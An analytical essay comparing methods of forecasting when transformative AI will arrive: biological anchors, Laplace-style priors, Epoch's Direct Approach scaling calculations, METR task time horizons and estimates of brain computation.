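Yudkowsky appears to expect AGI sooner than Cotra does, even though doubting biological comparisons does not by itself seem to favour early dates over late ones. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* gives Cotra's forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky refuses to name a median year but admits that his behaviour implies one well before 2050. He had also given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

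He thinks estimates like Cotra's are predictably too high. Researchers rarely forget how to do things, so the amount of computation known to be enough for AGI tends to fall, and people who want to build it will look for the method that needs the least. He suggests that in 1960 someone with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution, which would take about 1e43 operations. Gradient descent has since reduced the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should bring it closer to the computation needed to run a single brain.

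Yudkowsky thinks training might need even less computing power than that, because he considers brains inefficient. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, some of which a fast chip could do in sequence with far fewer operations. The brain's computation also uses about half a million times as much energy as the thermodynamic minimum. His picture of the requirement falling from evolution's computation towards a single brain's is only a concession to people who insist on biological anchors, and he warns against using it to pick a date.

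The Open Philanthropy of Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue objects that if Cotra's method would work, the computing power it needs is an upper bound, which makes the anchors informative. If it would not work, the true requirement could be higher, and Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling her estimate too high. He grants that there is "some justice" in this and replies that he is making two separate claims. The first is that the anchors provide very little information about when AGI will arrive. The second is that it will arrive sooner than Cotra thinks, which he bases on his own model of how knowledge accumulates.

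He gives much less support for the second claim. A method that needs less computing power may well exist without anyone finding it by 2040, and he says he knows far less about how fast knowledge grows than about whether better methods are possible. His short timelines therefore depend largely on his judgement that three decades is long enough for big changes in a field that so many people are working on.

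Yudkowsky also denies that admitting he might be wrong should push his forecast later. He argues that spreading the probability over more years can mean being very confident that AGI won't arrive soon. For example, someone could choose a median 50,000 years away because humans have already gone at least that long without building AGI. That person would be about 99% confident that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years.

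### The charge that hardware does the work

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism, arguing that the results of Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that computing power would keep getting cheaper. If it gets cheaper for long enough, developers can afford almost any requirement, including a rerun of evolution, and the details of the anchors hardly matter.

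He tested this by changing the hardware forecast. The model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computers were no better than those of 2020. The chance rose to 52% if the computing power a dollar buys improved by about three orders of magnitude, and to 78% with Cotra's full forecast of about seven orders of magnitude.

These results are less damaging than they may look. Each order of magnitude adds about six percentage points, roughly what one would expect when the requirement is spread over more than twenty orders of magnitude. The hardware forecast matters, but seven orders of magnitude is a very wide range for hardware uncertainty, and the forecast has much less effect on the probabilities for the next ten or twenty years.

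His broader complaint, that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, has held up better. Alexander recalls in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that nostalgebraist also warned, almost as an aside, against trusting the forecast of algorithmic progress, which Cotra said was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. This warning turned out to matter more than the main argument, because that forecast proved to be the model's main error.

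### Does the range survive?

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky defends the anchors as a tool for informing forecasts. He thinks they bound the date of transformative AI without pinpointing it. On this view, the anchors only need to give a wide range for the computing power required. Even if brains and machines use computation very differently, the requirement could still fall within a range of twenty orders of magnitude.

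Karnofsky also responds to "Platt's Law", the generalisation that people always forecast strong AI thirty years ahead, which Yudkowsky credits to Charles Platt. Cotra's 2020 report fits the law, with a median around 2050, but Karnofsky does not think that comparing it with earlier forecasts does much to undermine her report. Yudkowsky's own examples do not all fit the law closely, since Moravec's forecast was only 22 years ahead.

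A wide range is easier to defend but less informative. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls the report the most useful the commenter had seen on the subject, but doubts that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, even if they start from a naive position. Even a wide range assumes that human researchers are searching for intelligence not much less efficiently than evolution did. Yudkowsky denies that anyone knows this. In 2021 he suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a human brain would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

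By February 2026, Alexander thought events had favoured Cotra on this point. Yudkowsky had expected a change of method too large to count as ordinary algorithmic progress, and none had occurred. More compute had kept producing better models in a mostly predictable way. Alexander identified one break in the trend, around 2024, when developers began to gain a lot from test-time compute (letting a model do more computation while it works on an answer), but he thought this was too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. He still gave Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AI would come early either because deep learning paid off quickly, which seems to have happened, or because someone found something better.

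One of Alexander's critics replied that test-time compute was the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. GPT-5 had broken the pattern of hundredfold jumps in training compute, yet progress had sped up, in large part because of the new method. Test-time compute had therefore changed the relationship between training compute and performance on which Cotra's forecast depended. Others objected that the method was worth perhaps two years of progress but that the gains would not continue, because using more computation per answer eventually costs more than hiring a person.

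The critic also rejected the way Cotra combined her estimates. If a calculation multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of four or five. Rough estimates often succeed this way, but only when every guess is roughly right, and averaging several methods does not help if the process that produced them is unsound. Almost all of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms, and the critic took this as a sign that the calculation did not reflect how human intelligence arose. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. The critic thought that if the method could produce such an anchor, there was reason to doubt the middle ones too.

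Test-time compute seems to be a real but so far modest change in how AI uses computation. If it were equivalent to a further tenfold increase in training compute, the effect would be small next to the range of the anchors, and a forecaster could treat it as algorithmic progress. Moravec's estimate left out training altogether, so Cotra made a better choice of what to measure. But steady progress since 2020 cannot settle whether the training compute needed for transformative AI falls within her range. Yudkowsky's main objection was about this question, and nobody can test it properly until such a system exists.

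### Forecasting without the anchors

Someone who discards the anchors still has to decide how likely AGI is in the next decade. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposes a way to estimate this while ignoring nearly everything about how AI works. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year, this person learns only how much effort and computing power went into the research, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

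Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After n failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as an attempt, there were 64 failures, so the chance of success is 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20% for the 16 years up to 2036.

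But the rule also gives a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten years, or 99% if each month counts as an attempt. To address this problem, Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability. If this is 1/N, then in the version he favours, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures.

Davidson's best guess for N is 300, based on comparisons with other research, all of which he calls weak. He lists eleven ambitious technologies and discoveries that took a median of 75 years, but allows for the fact that he picked successes. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. With N at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 4%.

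The failure to build AGI so far is therefore weak evidence that it is hard. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. So someone who thinks AGI by 2036 is very unlikely must have assumed from the beginning that it was extremely hard.

Davidson then tried other definitions of an attempt. One was a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI, and another was a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. This table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

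| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting compute gives higher chances because he expected compute to grow quickly, so each year contains more attempts. To set the chance per attempt, he had to decide how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research effort. If spending grows slowly, his central inputs give a 13% chance by 2036 with one doubling and 4.4% with ten. He settled on about five. He then combined the different versions, set aside some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036 (with plausible values from 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

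His cautious case for spending assumed that the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. At the prices he forecast, that would buy about 6.5e26 FLOP, which the largest runs of 2026 have probably already exceeded. The attempts he spread over sixteen years have taken place in about six, without producing AGI by his definition. Within his framework, the probability he gave to those attempts succeeding no longer counts, and any remaining probability has to come from further growth in compute.

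### Counting by orders of magnitude

A simple version of this calculation treats each tenfold increase in the largest training run as one attempt and assumes that all runs up to 1e27 FLOP have failed. Under Laplace's rule, after n failures, the chance of success within the next m attempts is m/(n + 1 + m).

The answer depends on where the count begins. Davidson begins with the computation a dollar bought in 1956, about 650,000 operations by his figures, which is about 21 orders of magnitude below 1e27. He also considers beginning at 1e21 FLOP, the computation a brain performs in two weeks, reasoning that developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to find its faults. A third possible starting point is 1e24 FLOP, his estimate of the computation a brain performs from birth to about age 30.

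| Count begins at | Failures so far | Chance by 1e28 | Chance by 1e30 | Median requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar's worth of computing in 1956 | 21 | 4% | 12% | 1e49 |
| Two weeks of a brain (1e21) | 6 | 13% | 30% | 1e34 |
| Thirty years of a brain (1e24) | 3 | 20% | 43% | 1e31 |

The median number of further orders of magnitude needed is always one more than the number already tried, so a later start puts AGI much closer. The evidence is the same in every row, and the rows differ only in how much of the history counts as a serious attempt.

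The starting point matters less if the first attempt has a lower chance of success. If that chance is 5% instead of 50%, the chances by 1e30 become 7%, 11% and 12%, and the medians rise even further, to between 1e49 and 1e67.

The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, going from 1e27 to 1e30 takes a little over four years. If each calendar year since 1956 counts as an attempt, Laplace's rule gives only about a 6% chance of success in that time, half the 12% in the first row. But compute grew by an average of about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year between 1956 and 2026, while fivefold growth adds 0.7 a year. The next four years should therefore bring more progress than four average years if progress comes from compute, but not if it comes from time spent thinking.

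None of these distributions has an upper bound. In the first row, half the probability lies above 1e49, which is a hundred million times the median of Cotra's evolution anchor. Davidson lists this as a weakness, since his framework cannot include a point by which AGI would probably exist. The later starting points also rely on estimates of the brain. Similar biological estimates raised his central figure for compute from about 10% to 15%, mainly by justifying a later start. Someone who fully accepts Yudkowsky's argument cannot use such estimates and has to choose a starting point on other grounds, such as what existing models can do.

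## The view that current models are a better guide than brains

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with the brain can start from models that already exist. A language model's error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, so forecasters can extend the curve and ask how low the error must go before the model is transformative. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) developed a method for doing this at Epoch AI, called the Direct Approach, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. The explainer *Now this is forecasting* describes Cotra's method as indirect because it estimates a stand-in for performance.

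Barnett had made a cruder attempt in 2021, when he extended the trend in language models' prediction error until it crossed estimates of human-level performance. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, he explains that prediction error falls towards a floor that no finite amount of compute reaches, and that he had in effect treated this floor as human level. He needed to know how close to the floor a model must get to match human performance.

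He and Besiroglu answer that a model is close enough when an expert cannot tell its work from a human's over the length of text that matters, such as a scientific paper. They assume that a model that passes this test is competent, because a judge could use any consistent flaw in its papers to pick them out. A competent model need not pass, since a chess program can play far better than any grandmaster and still be easy to recognise. The compute needed for indistinguishable text is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

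### From prediction error to length of text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, L, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. Even a perfect model would have some minimum loss, E, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap L − E measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

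Now suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time, starting with even odds on whether a human or the model wrote it. An ideal judge knows how likely each of them was to write each token. If the next word had a 2% chance of coming from the human and a 1% chance of coming from the model, the odds in favour of the human double. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, and each token of human text adds L − E on average. To reach odds of r to 1, the judge therefore needs about

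Tokens = ln(r) / (L − E)

At odds of 10 to 1, ln(r) is 2.3, so with a gap of 0.023 it would take about 100 tokens on average to identify the model. In any one test, the odds rise and fall before they settle.

A real judge needs more tokens than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person learns from each token more slowly by a constant factor s, the slowdown, and so needs s times as many tokens. They call this larger number of tokens the model's k-performance. The formula is the same if the person notices only one in every s pieces of evidence. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a chess model, the model should play about as well as a grandmaster, because most games end before then.

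The last step connects the gap to compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in the 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, fitted this formula to the losses of several hundred models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of compute C, a bigger model has to train on less text. At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The two terms then stay in proportion as compute grows, and both shrink at the same rate, which gives

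L − E ∝ 1 / C^(αβ/(α + β))

Chinchilla's exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Their product divided by their sum is 0.154, so the gap falls as compute to the power 0.154. Barnett and Besiroglu give the ingredients and plot the result without printing this number. They call the relation between compute and k-performance linear, which can be true only on logarithmic axes. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, does the same derivation and finds a gap of 1070/C^0.154, which agrees with the Chinchilla constants. The full relation is

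Tokens = s × ln(r) × C^0.154 / 1070

Text ten times as long therefore takes 10^(1/0.154) times as much compute, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude more. Doubling the length takes about 90 times as much.

### How sensitive the answer is

Liu applies the formula to GPT-4. With 2e25 FLOP of training compute, its gap should be about 0.14, so a judge with a slowdown of 10 would need about 170 tokens, or 150 words, to reach odds of 10 to 1. For the judge to need 4,000 words, the length of a scientific paper and 27 times as many, a model would take about two billion times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 4e34 FLOP. Liu estimates that this would cost 200 years of world output, and concludes that the first AGI will not be a scaled-up GPT.

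This conclusion depends heavily on the fitted exponents, and the original fit was wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. Fitting the same formula to these points gave exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The original fit also implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new fit gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla itself.

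With the new exponents, the gap falls as compute to the power 0.178, and text ten times as long takes about 5.6 more orders of magnitude of compute instead of 6.5. The table uses each fit's own constants to show how much compute is needed before a judge requires a given number of tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1.

| Length of text | 2022 fit, slowdown 10 | 2024 fit, slowdown 10 | 2022 fit, slowdown 50 | 2024 fit, slowdown 50 |
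|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2e30 | 3e28 | 7e25 | 3e24 |
| 10,000 tokens | 8e36 | 1e34 | 2e32 | 1e30 |
| 100,000 tokens | 3e43 | 5e39 | 7e38 | 5e35 |

For a text of 10,000 tokens, correcting the fitting error lowers the requirement by two to three orders of magnitude, without new experiments or any change to the theory.

The new exponents are themselves uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a very narrow confidence interval for the best split between parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying an interval that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reconstructed the Chinchilla results from 115 points in a figure and also found that the interval should be more than forty times wider.

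There may be a theoretical reason to expect a value between the two fits. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of today's language models fix both exponents at one-third, whatever text the models learn from. The gap would then fall as compute to the power one-sixth, and text ten times as long would always take six more orders of magnitude of compute. Better data or design would change the constants A and B but not this rate. Their formula fits three families of models reasonably well, but they present it as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

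Forecasters have to extrapolate far beyond current models. Chinchilla used about 6e23 FLOP, and a requirement of 1e35 is eleven orders of magnitude higher. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that size would need about 6e17 tokens, some 400,000 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Liu and Gore think training is limited more by the number of steps than by the supply of new text, so developers might be able to reuse data, although nobody has shown that this works at anything like that scale.

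### The judge and the text

Epoch had little evidence for the other two inputs, the slowdown and the necessary length of text, so it polled its own staff. The median answer for the slowdown was about 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. For the length, the 15th and 85th percentiles were roughly 3,100 and 142,000 tokens.

With the 2022 exponents and median inputs, the formula gives about 2e34 FLOP. If the two inputs are independent, the 15th percentile is about 1e27 FLOP and the 85th is about 3e41. Barnett criticised Cotra's distribution as relatively uninformative because it spanned more than twenty orders of magnitude. His method replaces her estimates of the brain with data on real models, but the middle 70% of his distribution still spans about fourteen orders of magnitude, because the exponent magnifies uncertainty about the judge and the text.

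Experiments could reduce this uncertainty. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for deciding quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. They also suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then comparing its upper bounds with the compute that programs needed to master those games. Liu points out that working out how well an ideal judge would do in the first experiment requires the true probability that a human would write a given phrase, which is hard to estimate because many possible phrases appear in no collection of text. Liu suggests using two language models as the sources instead, since their probabilities are known.

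Liu also makes a rough estimate of the slowdown from an online game called "Human or Not?". Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after seeing about 30 to 50 tokens. If every bot had been GPT-4, these results would imply a slowdown of 5 to 14. However, the game used several models, and the players were not trained judges. Using a slowdown of 10 instead of Epoch's median of 53 would raise the compute requirement by almost five orders of magnitude.

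### Barnett's range

In the same post, Barnett writes that the method convinced him that about 1e40 FLOP was "a reasonable hard upper bound" for training transformative AI with 2022 algorithms. His central estimate was between 1e30 and 1e35 FLOP.

Barnett reached these figures by judging how long a text Chinchilla could write while reasoning coherently. He suggests that someone who thinks it could write a tweet but not a short blog post should put the slowdown between 10 and 50. This roughly matches the formula, under which a judge would need about 96 tokens at a slowdown of 10 and 480 at a slowdown of 50. Epoch puts the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens. Extending the curve to that length gives about 5e30 FLOP with the larger slowdown and 2e35 with the smaller one, close to Barnett's central range.

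Calling 1e40 a hard bound seems too strong. With the 2022 exponents and a slowdown of 10, 1e40 is enough for coherence over about 30,000 tokens, or five or six papers. If transformative work requires coherence over a book of 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives 3e43. The 2024 fit supports Barnett's bound better, since 1e40 is then enough for about 115,000 tokens. The bound therefore depends on the disputed exponents and on the assumption that transformative work requires coherence over no more than a paper, or at most a book.

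Barnett called the approach very speculative and thought it would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he suspected the existing alternatives were even worse. One commenter put the ends of Barnett's central range into Davidson's model, which accepts any estimate of the computing power required, and got dates of 2029 and 2044. Assuming faster returns to software research brought the later date forward to 2033.

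Epoch AI later turned the method into a full forecast, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. Because the formula gives an upper bound, the model moves the estimates towards 1e25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2023. It multiplies their distance above 1e25, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so a requirement of 1e32 FLOP becomes 1e30. The page explains why the estimates should come down but doesn't derive the fraction. With Epoch's assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch warns that these probabilities do not represent its authors' overall views.

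*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces some of the assumptions in Epoch's model with those of forecasters from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The model still predicts transformative AI by 2070, but the forecasters gave that less than a 20% chance. They presumably doubted that reaching the required compute would be enough.

### What imitation can miss

One commenter objected to the mathematics in Barnett's post, pointing out that E is the lowest loss that one kind of model can reach on one collection of text, which need not equal the true unpredictability of human language. Barnett agreed, but replied that the two should be close if the models are flexible enough. He conceded that models' limits, such as how much text they can consider at once, give reason to doubt this.

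The gap between a model's loss and E would have to fall to about 0.004 before a judge with a slowdown of 10 needed a full 5,600-token paper. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03, about seven times as large, so measuring a model's loss could not establish that the gap was small enough.

The derivation also assumes that the statistics of language stay the same throughout and that a long enough sample reveals all its patterns. But a real text can depend on events outside it or on something written hundreds of pages earlier. One commenter thought these assumptions made the forecasts too early. Nuño Sempere, in his *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), found the approach elegant but questioned its treatment of the judge. He thought it might be better to assume that people sometimes misread the evidence, because those who knew they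 updated too slowly could correct for it. He also noted that a model could be almost indistinguishable most of the time and then make one glaring mistake, as image generators did with hands.

A more serious worry is that good imitation may not produce new science. Important papers go beyond earlier work, so a model could reproduce the existing literature perfectly and discover nothing. Barnett replied that language models already wrote original poems, which suggested they were learning how to do what people do. Another commenter answered that scientists also have to observe the world, which is why they spend so much on equipment. Barnett accepted this. He said he was trying to predict when models could reason reliably at length, and admitted that it was questionable to assume transformative AI would follow.

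This exchange weakens the claim that the estimate is an upper bound. If a judge could examine a paper's data and repeat its experiments, a model that passed would have to be able to do research. But then we might not be able to use the curve for predicting internet text to estimate how much compute that model needs. The curve is more relevant if the judge sees only the text, but passing is then weaker evidence that the model can do research.

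Other objections suggest that the bound is much too high. A system could do excellent research in a style that is obviously a machine's. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable but its writing less human, so its k-performance could fall as its ability rises. Models also benefit from test-time compute, which the formula leaves out. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity for running models as agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for all compute capacity.

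Both developments are good reasons not to use the upper bound as a central estimate, though neither refutes it. Epoch expected the bound to be at most a few orders of magnitude too high if models that predict the next token remained dominant. In a sense they have remained dominant, but pretraining on text now accounts for less of their abilities.

Forecasters could instead extrapolate performance on tasks, which avoids having to interpret the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula relates the training budget directly to accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. But a benchmark has a maximum score, and nobody knows what score would make a model transformative.

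### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a scale that has no maximum in principle. It estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time the tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself may finish a two-hour task much sooner. Cotra's effective horizon length is a different measure, which concerns training.

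Horizons have lengthened quickly. METR measured a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

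The Direct Approach would not have predicted this. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 200-fold. The largest known training run grew 24-fold over roughly the same period, which by the 2022 formula should increase the length of text indistinguishable from a person's only 1.6-fold. Even if algorithms had also become ten times more efficient every year, the increase would be less than fivefold. Evidently, either finishing a long task requires much less than imitating a person at length, or reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use account for most of the progress, and probably both are true.

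The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds its forecasts on METR's trend. It estimates how long a time horizon an AI needs to automate coding at an AI company and when the trend will reach that horizon, rather than how much compute transformative AI needs. In its model, automated coding then speeds up the rest of AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Halstead, puts the horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one.

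A simple extrapolation shows how much this matters. Suppose the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | early 2027 | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year | late 2027 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
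| Three working years | spring 2028 | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| Thirty working years | early 2029 | early 2030 | early 2033 |

Kokotajlo's change brings the date forward by six or seven months at his group's doubling times. A tenfold increase in the required horizon delays the date by about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. A tenfold increase in the required compute causes a similar delay while spending is still growing. But the required horizons in the table span less than three orders of magnitude, so the dates are much closer together than those from compute estimates.

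This precision is partly illusory because the required horizon is a judgement, much like the required length of text in the Direct Approach. Kokotajlo could cut his by two-thirds because no measurement fixed it. The forecast also depends on the required success rate. METR reports an 80% horizon as well, which is shorter than the 50% horizon. If it were a fifth as long, a forecaster who required 80% reliability would have to add about nine months, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

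The measurements have also become unreliable for long tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate would fall to one half, so the estimated horizon depends on the shape of the curve that METR chose to fit. METR also said that its June figures were not robust. A working year is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so nobody can check whether the trend is continuing towards the horizons that forecasters require.

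Someone could also doubt that any horizon on these tasks would be enough. METR needs tasks that it can describe completely and score consistently, but much of a researcher's job is deciding what to work on and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. If those skills do not improve with the horizon, an AI could complete year-long programming projects and still be unable to run a research group. A forecaster who takes this seriously has to give it some probability, just as a compute forecaster has to give some probability to no amount of compute being enough.

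The forecast still depends on growth in compute, even though the table does not show it. Horizons lengthened while developers were spending several times more on training each year, and they may lengthen more slowly once spending levels off. If the required horizon is one working year, the trend has to last only about two more years at the current rate. Anyone who requires a much longer horizon also has to predict how long developers can keep buying more compute.

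## The view that the requirement is far higher, and the dispute over the brain

Cotra's anchors start from the estimate that a human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that the true figure is at least 100,000 times higher, which would make most of her training estimates far too low. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest.

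They set a high bar. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at a human's cost or less, and must be in wide use. They list ten things that must all happen, such as inventing the algorithms, building cheap robots and avoiding a war that causes long delays. They give each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply to get 0.4%. The lowest of the ten is the 16% chance that running an AI as capable as a person will cost less than $25 an hour, which depends on how much computing the brain does.

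### Why a brain might perform 1e20 operations a second

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders begin with Cotra's 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s and add five orders of magnitude. Three of these are for the complexity of neurons. A synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, contains hundreds of proteins, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that it would need so many if all it did was store a number. They also cite Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a trained network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single neuron from the cortex.

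The other two orders of magnitude come from timing. Cotra counts computation only when a signal reaches a synapse, about once a second. But a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, so the computation that determines whether it fires must run about as often. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare Cotra's method to estimating the size of a file by counting only the 1s. With both corrections, they estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s.

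They assume that an H100 chip does 1e15 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. Running a brain's worth of computation would then have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour in 2023, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times too expensive.

They don't assume that an AI has to do as much computation as a brain. They give a 10% probability to each of ten possible requirements, from 1e16 FLOP/s or less to 1e25 or more, which puts 80% within four orders of magnitude of the brain. They also give a 50% chance that hardware improvements make computation about ten times cheaper, a 40% chance of about 100 times, and an 8% chance of more than that. Combining the two distributions gives 16%.

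This number is quite sensitive to how it is calculated. It leaves out combinations that cost almost exactly $25 an hour, and including them would raise it to 25%. Keeping the rest of their method but returning the estimate for the brain to 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s would raise it to about 66%. Their final forecast would still be only about 1.6%, so their pessimism about 2043 comes mostly from the other nine steps.

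### From running a system to training one

The 16% is about the cost of running a finished system. Training compute also depends on how much experience the system needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think Cotra's lifetime anchor is probably right, because people learn skilled jobs in about 30 years. That is roughly a billion seconds, so if the brain performs 1e21 FLOP/s, training would take about 1e30 FLOP.

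They get a second figure by correcting an estimate from the chip company Cerebras of the computing power needed to train a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. They multiply it by 1,000 because real neurons are more complex, by 10,000 because people take in more data, and by ten because they doubt one of the company's shortcuts. This gives 8e34 FLOP, which they consider closer to the truth. They point out that 1e30 to 1e35 is not especially high by Cotra's standards.

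Using their brain figure in Cotra's formula makes the requirement much higher, because a brain figure ten times as high means about 63 times as much training compute. The table shows her medians scaled up accordingly.

| How the system learns | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e20 | Brain at 1e21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As efficiently as a person, over 30 years | 1e24 | 1e29 | 1e30 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 1e40 | 6e41 |
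| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 3e43 | 2e45 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 1e47 | 6e48 |

To reach a requirement above 1e40 this way, someone has to believe both that neurons are extremely complex and that machines learn much less efficiently than people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe the first claim but think Cotra's assumptions about data are "much too severe". Someone who accepted both claims would have a strong case that training transformative AI is out of reach for a very long time.

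### How Carlsmith arrives at 1e15

Cotra took her brain figure from Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

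He was looking for an amount that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to span the river, but a better design might use fewer.

**Counting signals.** Carlsmith relies most on a method that adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. For synapses, the calculation is

FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

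The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which makes 1e13 to 1e15 signals a second in total. The brain's energy use suggests that the rate can't be much higher. According to one estimate, neurons firing 1.8 times a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

When a signal arrives, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. A computer can model this with a single addition. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations in case details matter, such as how the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The total for synapses is therefore 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

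He separately estimates the computing power needed to model whether each neuron fires. The amount depends on how detailed the model of the neuron has to be, as this table of his estimates for the whole brain shows.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 1e15 |
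| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions | 1e17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 1e21 |
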